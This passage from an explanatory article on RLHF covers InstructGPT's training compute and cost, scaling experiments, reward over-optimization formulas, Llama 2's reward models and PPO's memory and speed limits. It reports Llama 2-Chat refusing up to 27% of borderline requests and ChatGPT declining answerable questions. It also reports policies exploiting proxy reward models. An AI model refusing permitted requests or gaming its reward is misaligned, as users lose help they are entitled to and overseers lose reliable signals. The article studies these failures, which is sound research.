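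average of [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(t)

where the first average is over users' prompts x and the policy's answers y, and the second is over pre-training texts t. The constant γ, which the team set to 27.8, determines how much the pre-training text counts. "InstructGPT" usually means the models trained with this mixture, and the results above refer to them.

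Without worked examples in the prompt, the mixture recovered less of the lost performance. GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, RLHF alone lowered this to 13.1, and the mixture raised it only to 15.2. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the whole drop, since the model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 15.8.

The team also tried a simpler solution, a stronger KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even with a penalty 100 times the usual strength, the losses on SQuAD and DROP remained, and the reward dropped considerably. One likely reason is that the training program calculates the penalty only on the policy's answers to users' prompts. The policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those answers and still change elsewhere, whereas random pre-training text covers almost everything GPT-3 had learned to predict.

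The amount of pre-training text per episode was a compromise. With four texts, the policy often still got worse at predicting pre-training text during the run. In preliminary tests, 32 texts led to better human ratings, but training took several times as long.

### What the 60 petaflop/s-days paid for

Ouyang and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and that training the full InstructGPT took 60, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. They concluded that making a model more useful through RLHF took little compute compared with making it larger, at least for the tasks of OpenAI's customers.

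OpenAI didn't break down the 60 petaflop/s-days, so the figures below for each part are estimates based on the counting rules given earlier.

| Part of the training | Calculation | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 prompts × 16 passes × 2,048 tokens × 6 × 175 billion | 5.1 |
| Pre-training text | 8 × 256,000 texts × 2,048 tokens × 6 × 175 billion | 51 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium episodes | 256,000 episodes × 600 tokens × 10 × 175 billion | 3 |
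| Reinforcement learning, longest episodes | 256,000 episodes × 2,048 tokens × 10 × 175 billion | 11 |

The first row tests the method against the reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days and comes within 4%. It assumes that every example filled the model's 2,048-token window. The examples actually averaged about 450 tokens, including their answers, which would give 1.1 petaflop/s-days. The close match therefore suggests that the program padded short examples to full length, or that the team counted them as if it had.

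The figure of 51 petaflop/s-days for pre-training text also assumes that each of the 2 million texts filled the context window, for a total of 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of what GPT-3 had trained on. The assumption is safer here because pre-training normally uses full windows.

For reinforcement learning, the factor of 10 comes from the per-token compute figures given earlier, leaving out the reward model and value function, which add little. The main unknown is episode length. Users' prompts averaged 166 tokens, so an average episode of 600 tokens would include an answer of more than 400 tokens, and the true average could be lower.

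The pre-training text and reinforcement learning together come to 54 to 62 petaflop/s-days, which fits the reported 60. On this estimate, 80 to 95% of what people usually call InstructGPT's RLHF compute was repeated pre-training, and reinforcement learning itself used 0.1 to 0.3% of GPT-3's training compute.

Adding pre-training text made little difference to labellers' preferences, so the reinforcement learning that made people prefer the answers took roughly 3 to 11 petaflop/s-days. Most of the remaining compute went to restoring benchmark scores. The 2020 summarization run had taken about 8 petaflop/s-days, by a similarly rough estimate. InstructGPT's policy was 26 times as large but went through a quarter as many episodes, so the compute for reinforcement learning had hardly grown, if at all.

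However, counting operations understates how long reinforcement learning took. The team found that including the pre-training text doubled the training time, so the text took up only half the time even though it accounted for most of the operations. Reinforcement learning is slow because writing answers one token at a time leaves much of a GPU idle. If the doubling also applied to the largest model, the reinforcement learning part performed only a sixteenth to a fifth as many operations per second as the pre-training part.

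### The cost in money and labour

If GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, as estimated, then 51 petaflop/s-days of pre-training would have cost about $170,000. Reinforcement learning took about the same time on the same machines, so the whole run might have cost about $340,000. OpenAI put the labour at about 20,000 hours, or 500 hours for each of the 40 contractors. The company did not publish their pay, but at $10 to $20 an hour the labour would have cost between $200,000 and $400,000, roughly the same as the computing, as in the Atari experiments.

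This covers only the final run, not the runs needed to try different settings. Ouyang and colleagues tested a wide range of learning rates for reinforcement learning on the smaller policies but only two on the largest, because of limited compute. A company that had already trained GPT-3 could afford a single RLHF run on it, but not dozens.

An outsider with $1 million to spend in 2022 could have paid for labour and computing on InstructGPT's scale, but not for pre-training GPT-3.

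### What GPT-3's users contributed

InstructGPT started from GPT-3's parameters and also used prompts from GPT-3's users as training data. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020 through an API, a service that lets other people's programs send prompts to the model, and people were using it for real tasks.

People who used GPT-3 had learned to write openings for it to continue, such as the start of a list of baby names, and rarely gave it instructions. OpenAI therefore asked labellers to invent instructions. They based some on plans that people had described when applying for access, after another labeller had reworded the plans in general terms to protect the applicants' privacy. The team used these prompts and written answers to train an early InstructGPT by supervised learning alone, and released it in January 2021.

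Users of this model did write instructions, and OpenAI collected the ones they typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. A notice there told users that OpenAI might use their prompts for training. The team removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took at most about 200 prompts from any one user. Users supplied 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning.

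To see how well existing datasets could replace this material, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions. They used about a million examples from each, roughly 80 times the 12,725 prompts with written answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. A GPT-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning on the 12,725 prompts also did slightly better than either.

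The researchers blamed the tasks in the public datasets, which favour questions that a program can mark automatically, such as classification and short factual answers. These made up only about 18% of what API users wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The written answers may also have been better, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. But the 13,000 written examples were more useful for training than a million from the public datasets.

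OpenAI could have paid people to invent all the prompts, as it did for most of the written answers, but that would have cost more and relied on guesses about what users wanted. A less capable model would have attracted fewer customers with serious tasks, so the use of customers' prompts as data also depended indirectly on the scale of GPT-3's pre-training.

However, the users were an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted people from a waiting list that had begun with its employees' contacts. The paper claims only that the method can align a model with a specific group of people, in this case the labellers, the researchers who instructed them and OpenAI's customers.

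### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

In January 2022, InstructGPT models became the default in OpenAI's API. OpenAI called this the first use of its alignment research in a product, but noted in a footnote that the deployed versions used a slightly different training method from the one in the paper. According to Scale AI, quoted in VentureBeat, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, one of its 2022 models, with supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and highly scored model answers. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was a true RLHF model, but it came out only in the last week of November 2022.

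So when OpenAI reported that August that customers on average preferred InstructGPT to its base models, most of those customers were probably using models trained without PPO. Human judgements of model answers had still shaped those models by determining which answers went into the training data.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, two days after text-davinci-003. The launch post (OpenAI, 2022) calls it a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in data collection. For the supervised stage, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI added the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogues. For the reward model, trainers talked with the chatbot, and the team picked one of its messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. The team then trained the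 policy with PPO and repeated the process several times.

ChatGPT started from a new base model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. GPT-3.5's training compute is estimated at about 30,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly eight times that of GPT-3. OpenAI did not publish how many labels or how much compute it used for ChatGPT's preference training. If the final run had used the same 60 petaflop/s-days as InstructGPT's, it would have added 0.2% to the base model's compute.

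ChatGPT also had some of the faults of earlier RLHF models. It was often wordy, which OpenAI attributed to reward over-optimization and to trainers' preference for long answers that looked thorough. The 2020 reward models had shown the same bias towards length. ChatGPT also stated falsehoods convincingly. OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

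OpenAI made ChatGPT free during what it called a research preview and asked users to report bad answers through the interface. Anyone who signed up could give feedback, whereas for InstructGPT OpenAI had collected prompts from developers who had waited for access.

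## Experiments on whether larger models gain more from preference training

Between its 2020 summarizers and InstructGPT, OpenAI changed the labels, the tasks and the base model, so comparing the two reveals little about the effect of size. Since 2021, researchers have run a better test by training models of several sizes in the same way. They agree that a larger model is better after preference training, and most of their evidence suggests it loses less of its other abilities. It is less clear that the training adds more to a large model than to a small one. In several experiments it added less, probably because the reward model stayed the same while the policy got better.

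### Seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic pre-trained seven language models on 400 billion tokens each for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. By the 6 × N × D rule, pre-training took about 0.4 petaflop/s-days for the smallest model and 1,400 for the largest, or 40% of GPT-3's compute.

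The team compared imitation, which is supervised fine-tuning on good answers alone, with preference modelling, which trains a reward model on pairs of good and bad answers. On tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summarizing, preference modelling did much better than imitation, and its lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods did about equally well on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as writing code that passes its tests.

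Size also affected whether a model benefited from an extra stage of preference training, which Anthropic ran before training on comparisons for the final task. That stage used millions of pairs taken from votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and from reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. When only 500 comparisons were available for the final task, the extra stage helped models with more than about 1 billion parameters but not smaller ones.

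Human judges, however, may not notice all the improvement that comes with size. When contractors compared Anthropic's models in conversation, before any preference training, their ratings rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the similar ratings to the brief instructions and the contractors' incentive to finish quickly.

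### Small models lost abilities that large ones kept

The following year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to models of the same seven sizes. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Most experiments used about 140,000 of these comparisons. Unlike OpenAI, the team did not mix pre-training text into the reinforcement learning.

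The researchers tested each model on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Without worked examples in the prompt, average scores fell after RLHF for the small models but rose for those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the two largest models did about as well as before RLHF. The loss of ability caused by RLHF, known as the alignment tax, had therefore disappeared by 13 billion parameters. Pre-training a model of that size took about 360 petaflop/s-days, or a tenth of GPT-3's compute.

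Programming followed the same pattern. The team fine-tuned its models on Python code, then gave them RLHF on conversations that contained almost no code. This lowered the small models' scores on a programming test and raised the largest model's. The gain was modest, and adding a few code examples to the prompt of the model without RLHF worked slightly better.

Bai and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models forget less during fine-tuning. But their comparisons may also have put the small models at a disadvantage, because nearly all the replies that crowdworkers judged came from models with 52 billion parameters. The reward model had therefore been trained on few replies like those a small model writes.

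InstructGPT doesn't fit the pattern. RLHF alone lowered its HellaSwag score, even though it was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model, while Anthropic's two largest models improved on that benchmark. Anthropic had skipped supervised fine-tuning on written answers and used different prompts and labels. Size seems to reduce the alignment tax, but the training method can still cause one in a large model.

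OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4's average exam results were nearly equal before and after RLHF. If outside estimates are right, GPT-4 used about 170 times as much pre-training compute as Anthropic's largest model. The result shows that RLHF can leave a very large model's knowledge intact, but it can't show a trend with size because OpenAI published the comparison for only one model.

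### Similar gains at every size

Bai and colleagues converted crowdworkers' choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. When they plotted these scores against model size, the lines for models with and without RLHF were roughly parallel, so RLHF had improved small and large models by similar amounts, and the large ones stayed ahead. Truthfulness was an exception, as RLHF helped the large models on TruthfulQA and the effect grew with size.

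The reward during training behaved similarly. It rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, with about the same slope for policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model. Bai and colleagues offer an explanation for the square root. KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at the starting policy, so it grows with the square of a small change in the policy. The reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because the starting policy has not yet been optimized for it. Doubling a small change therefore doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL divergence.

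To check cheaply for over-optimization, the team split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to test it. Their scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used for training began to score the policy higher than the test model did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Both halves of the data could contain the same errors, so this test probably missed some of them.

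### Two formulas for reward over-optimization

Measuring over-optimization with human judges takes many labels at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the true standard and called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

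One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers, but picked a description of a tornado as the best of 100. The proxy's score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold reward, in standard deviations. The team found that these formulas fitted the curves:

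best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α / (2β), where R = α² / (4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = β × d.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

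Here is a curve for reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.39 |
| 55 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.39 |
| 225 | 15 | 0.88 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Between 25 and 100 nats, this policy would get at least 94% of the possible gain, but at 403 nats it would be no better than when it started.

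With larger reward models, the peak was higher and farther out. In the reinforcement learning experiments, α was about the same for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.18 would raise the peak from 1.48 to 1.86 and move it from 55 to 106 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty didn't increase the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the training early would have. They warn that this could depend on their settings. Their policies also had at least 1.2 billion parameters and had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, unlike the GPT-2 model that wrote gibberish without a penalty.

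Over-optimization also occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length.

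Scoring with the gold model is convenient but makes the test lenient. OpenAI built the gold model and the proxies from the same family of pre-trained models, so they may share errors, and the experiment doesn't measure any difference between the gold model's scores and real people's judgments.

### Larger policies gained less from a fixed reward model

Gao and colleagues also optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxies. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward but improved less. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. These results are only suggestive because the experiment compared just two policy sizes.

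Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested policies of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. With a reward model fixed at 32 billion parameters, the average gain from RLHF on three tests of mathematics, science and programming fell from 4.4 percentage points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. Gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters.

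Extra reinforcement learning brought little further improvement. The reward kept rising as the policy trained on over 200,000 prompts, but scores on most of the reasoning benchmarks improved quickly and then levelled off. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one helped, but going from 8 to 16 added little. *Does RLHF Scale?* concludes that RLHF uses extra compute less efficiently than pre-training does. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that using a larger share of newly collected prompts made the policy worse, which suggests that good prompts were scarce.

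The studies measured different things, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict the parallel lines in Anthropic's results. Elo scores have no maximum, whereas on an exam a strong policy has already solved the easier problems, so the same improvement in skill may add fewer points. Hou and colleagues also used tasks with correct answers and trained their reward models partly on correctness, so their results apply only loosely to human preferences.

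A likelier reason for much of the decline is that good answers are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on three sets of comparisons. It predicted people's choices 74% of the time for replies from their earliest model, 70% for replies that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% for replies from models already trained with RLHF. A large policy starts out writing good answers, so the reward model must make these harder distinctions from the beginning.

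A larger model can end with a higher score even if it gains less from preference training. A policy with 200 billion parameters that gains 1.9 points can still finish well above one with 9 billion that gains 4.4. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, learned faster and finished with higher scores when the reward came from an automatic check of whether the agent had completed its task.

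*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) complicates Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies don't over-optimize sooner. It studies reward models that write out a verdict instead of producing a number, and compares policies with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters trained against the same reward model. When the reward model answered directly, larger policies earned higher ratings. When it reasoned first, the largest policy reached the highest peak, but its ratings started to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run. The two papers' results can both hold, because Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point in KL divergence, and a policy can cover the same distance in fewer steps. In both studies, another model supplied the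 final ratings.

### Larger reward models help most where answers can be wrong

If a fixed reward model limits large policies, a larger reward model is the obvious remedy. Bai and colleagues found that reward model accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, as in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiments. Larger reward models also lost less accuracy when trained on conflicting goals. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness dropped by 7.4% for the smallest model but by only 1.5% for the largest.

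More accurate reward models improved the policy modestly. In one of Hou and colleagues' experiments, a 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 52.3, and training with a 32-billion-parameter one raised it to 53.5. But on AlignBench, a test of how well a model responds to general requests, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suspected that the larger one had overfitted the noise in people's preferences.

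In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in a much larger experiment. They trained reward models of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, ranked by users' votes. With more data, all three models got better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. On tests of judging whether an answer was correct, the smallest model never improved, the middle one improved on some, and the largest improved on all of them. But on tests of people's or GPT-4's general preferences, none of the models improved steadily with more data.

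In the same study, the team also trained the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models on 800,000 existing preference comparisons, without the Stack Exchange stage. The larger model picked the correct answer to difficult exam questions 79.0% of the time, against 68.0% for the smaller. It matched human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, only 68.1% of the time, against 66.2% for the smaller. At Stiennon and colleagues' rate of 1.8 points per doubling, a tenfold increase in size would have added about 6 points.

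One reason is that people disagree, so no model can predict their choices perfectly. Wang and colleagues also point to style. Their larger reward models relied less on length and formatting, but many of the human and AI judges still favoured longer answers. A reward model can therefore get better at judging content without agreeing with the labels more often.

How developers train a reward model can matter more than its size. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that in two earlier families of reward models, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better than those with 20 or 27 billion. Among its own models, which write out their reasoning before they judge and range from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, larger ones gained more from training. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), the reward models' loss followed a power law in size and compute, as pre-training loss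 does.

*CodeScaler* (2026) provides a rare comparison of policies trained with reward models of different sizes. Reinforcement learning with its reward models of 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters gave average scores of 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6 on programming benchmarks. An existing general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters gave 29.3. Making the specialized model nearly five times larger added 3.2 points, but training with even the smallest one gave a score 6.1 points higher than training with the general-purpose model.

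### New labels for a better policy

Reward models also improve with more labeled comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. The minimum number of comparisons wasn't noticeably lower for larger models.

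Above the minimum, returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers then beats the average by at most σ√(2 ln m). M comparisons can involve no more than 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. A limit of K nats on the KL divergence restricts the choice in a similar way. In the most favourable case, where every labelled answer is relevant to every prompt, the gain can't exceed

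σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2M)))

More labels can't raise this limit if K is the smaller of the two. If the labels are the constraint, letting the policy move further only makes over-optimization more likely.

To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward their proxies could reach closely followed √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The 500-fold increase in labels raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The researchers selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the result still needs to be tested with real reinforcement learning.

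The results of preference training depend a good deal on which answers people compare. Bai and colleagues trained two policies of 52 billion parameters using about 44,000 comparisons each. All of the first policy's comparisons came from their earliest model, while two thirds of the second's came from later and better models, including some already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports a larger gain in label efficiency from a method that updates the language model and the reward model as choices arrive and looks for comparisons that would reduce the reward model's uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched ordinary RLHF on a fixed set of 200,000. The thousandfold gain reported for a million choices is an extrapolation.

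Gao and colleagues' formula can be used for a rough estimate of how much new labels could help. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same, the final gold reward rises by β × d × ln k. In the example above, splitting the path to the peak into two stages would raise the gain from 1.48 to 2.50. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that the second reward model is as reliable as the first. Anthropic's reward model became less accurate as the answers it compared improved.

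## 2023 and 2024: repeated rounds of human feedback on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta disclosed far more about its Llama models than OpenAI did about GPT-4, and its papers are the best public record of preference training at industrial scale. For Llama 2, released in July 2023, Meta collected new comparisons every week and trained five successive versions with RLHF. Llama 3.1, released a year later, was nearly six times as large and went through six rounds of preference training, which no longer used PPO.

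### 1.4 million comparisons

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) started with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 written answers. They had set aside millions of public examples because fewer, more careful ones gave better results. They then checked 180 of the human-written answers against the model's own and found the model's were often just as good, so they moved most of the annotation effort to comparing answers.

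For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and chose the better one. They also rated how much better it was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the fourteenth. All 14 batches together had 1,418,091 comparisons, about 22 times as many as OpenAI's 2020 summarization project.

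Fresh batches of human comparisons kept the reward models accurate as each new version of the chatbot wrote different answers. Labeling also became harder as the chatbot improved, because annotators more often found the two answers in a pair about equally good.

Touvron and colleagues trained two reward models, one mainly on comparisons of helpfulness and the other mainly on comparisons of safety, because the safest reply to a dangerous request is often not the most helpful one. During reinforcement learning, they used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the answer was scored as probably unsafe, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

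| Annotators' verdict | Helpfulness model's accuracy | Safety model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Many of the pairs were close to ties, which helps explain why the overall figures look poor for more than a million labels. GPT-4, when simply asked to choose the better answer, was right only about 58% of the time on each test. Accuracy rose with the size of the reward model and the number of comparisons, and had not levelled off when Meta stopped collecting them.

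### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

For the first four versions, the team used rejection sampling, which is best-of-n sampling followed by supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated these answers, but the team also trained the smaller models on them. For the fifth version, the team added PPO after rejection sampling.

Progress was uneven. The third version, trained only on the best answers from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by training on the best answers from all earlier versions.

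By the third version of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's own reward models scored it above ChatGPT for both helpfulness and safety. The reward models may have favoured Llama 2-Chat because it was trained to score well on them, but GPT-4 also rated the final version above ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human raters saw little difference on about 4,000 prompts, where the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the rest.

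The prompts included no coding or reasoning, so they did not reveal the base model's weakness in programming. Llama 2 70B solved 29.9% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. Preference training brought Llama 2 level with ChatGPT in conversation, but nothing in the results suggests that it could have closed a gap like this in programming.

It also made the model too cautious. In *Llama 2 follow-up*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert noted that the chatbot refused up to 27% of borderline requests and had declined to explain how to make spicy mayonnaise.

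At the start of the project, many of Meta's researchers preferred supervised training and regarded reinforcement learning as unstable. They came to find reinforcement learning highly effective, especially given its cost. They argued that a model trained on written answers also learns from the bad ones and can't write better than the best of the people who wrote them, whereas people can judge answers that are better than any they could write.

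### A day or so of PPO

Touvron and colleagues ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations, with 512 answers in each. An iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so a full run took 18 to 37 hours.

Pre-training the same model took 1,720,320 GPU-hours. Meta didn't say how many GPUs it used for PPO, but with any plausible number, PPO would have taken far fewer GPU-hours than pre-training. With 256 GPUs, it would have taken 4,700 to 9,400 GPU-hours, or 0.3 to 0.5% of pre-training. With 1,000, it would have taken 1 to 2%. The longest run would have needed about 47,000 GPUs to match pre-training's GPU-hours.

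Reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic was smaller still. By the counting rules used earlier, 400 iterations took about 2.7 petaflop/s-days, or 0.03% of the 9,700 used for pre-training. This assumes that each answer and its preceding conversation came to 800 tokens, the average in Meta's comparisons, and that all the networks had 70 billion parameters. If Meta used 256 GPUs, each did about a twentieth as much arithmetic per second as in pre-training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning had been similarly slow for the compute it used.

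On the same assumptions, training a reward model for one pass over all 1.4 million comparisons took 11 petaflop/s-days, about four times as much as the PPO run. Neither figure includes the compute used to generate answers for rejection sampling or to train earlier versions.

### Why PPO strains memory

PPO has to hold four models in memory at once. It trains the policy and the value model, and these two take up most of the space. In a common set-up, each of their parameters needs 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and 12 for the optimizer, the algorithm that makes the changes. The optimizer keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of its gradients, at 4 bytes each. The reward model and the frozen starting model only read text, so they need just the 2 bytes for the parameter itself. With 70 billion parameters in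 each model, the sum is:

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Value model | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 140 GB |
| Frozen starting model | 2 | 140 GB |
| Total | | 2,520 GB |

That is about 2.5 terabytes, which fills 32 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. It leaves no room for activations, the intermediate results used in the backward pass, or for the text the policy generates. Llama 2's second reward model would add another 140 gigabytes if it were the same size.

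Less precise optimizers need less memory. In *LlamaRL*, a paper on Meta's later software, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) count only four times the memory of the parameters for a model in training, or 8 bytes per parameter if each number takes 2. They still put the minimum for PPO on Llama 3.1 405B at 512 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, even with a reward model of only 8 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, the models alone would fill the memory of about 173 GPUs.

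Meta had pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, so it could spare 512. The memory requirement was a much bigger obstacle for researchers without a cluster. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) left full PPO out of its experiments because of the method's "extreme cost" and instead used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them.

### Why generating text is slow

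A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory. Llama 2 70B's parameters take up 140 gigabytes. Split across eight A100 GPUs, each reading about 2 terabytes a second, they take about 9 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, so the processors are idle more than 99% of the time.

The remedy is to generate many answers at once, since one pass through the parameters can produce the next token of each. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) also reports that memory speed limits generation and that large batches help. But every answer needs its own cache of the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, and these caches soon fill the memory the models leave free.

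Meta's software at first slowed generation further, by a factor of about 20. To save memory, it split the model's parameters across GPUs, which fetched missing pieces from one another as needed. Training required one fetch for a whole text, but generation required a new one for every token. Touvron and colleagues removed most of the slowdown by collecting the full set of parameters on each server before generation and deleting the extra copies afterwards.

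Later software used memory more efficiently through PagedAttention, which assigns cache space in small blocks as an answer grows and lets several answers to one prompt share the prompt's part of the cache. It more than doubled the speed of rejection sampling for Llama 3, but generation remained the slowest part of RLHF. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at 60 to 70% of the total time, even with vLLM, a widely used program for fast generation.

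Some GPUs also sit idle while others work. Answers vary in length, and the program can't start the next update until all of them are finished. *HybridFlow* (2024) gives an example in which the GPUs holding the policy and the value model are idle for a third of the time.

Wu and colleagues put generation and training on separate GPUs and ran them simultaneously. This let them spread each copy of the model over fewer GPUs for generation than for training, and use lower-precision numbers for generation. The table compares this with a conventional set-up, in which the same GPUs do both jobs in turn. Each step includes 2,048 answers.

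| Policy | H100 GPUs | Conventional | LlamaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 256 | 22.5 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| 70 billion | 256 | 82.3 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
| 405 billion | 1,024 | 635.8 seconds | 59.5 seconds |

Part of the tenfold speedup on the largest model came from the less precise numbers, but a step still took only 100.5 seconds without them. These tests used maths problems that were marked automatically, so they left out the reward and value models. Full RLHF would be slower.

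Working in parallel means the policy learns from answers generated by a slightly older version of itself. According to *HetRL* (2025), this lowers accuracy and takes more memory. Wu and colleagues corrected for the difference between the versions, and their 8-billion-parameter model did about as well on maths tests as one trained conventionally. They did not publish this comparison for the larger models.

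### Preference training without reinforcement learning

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip most of this machinery. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

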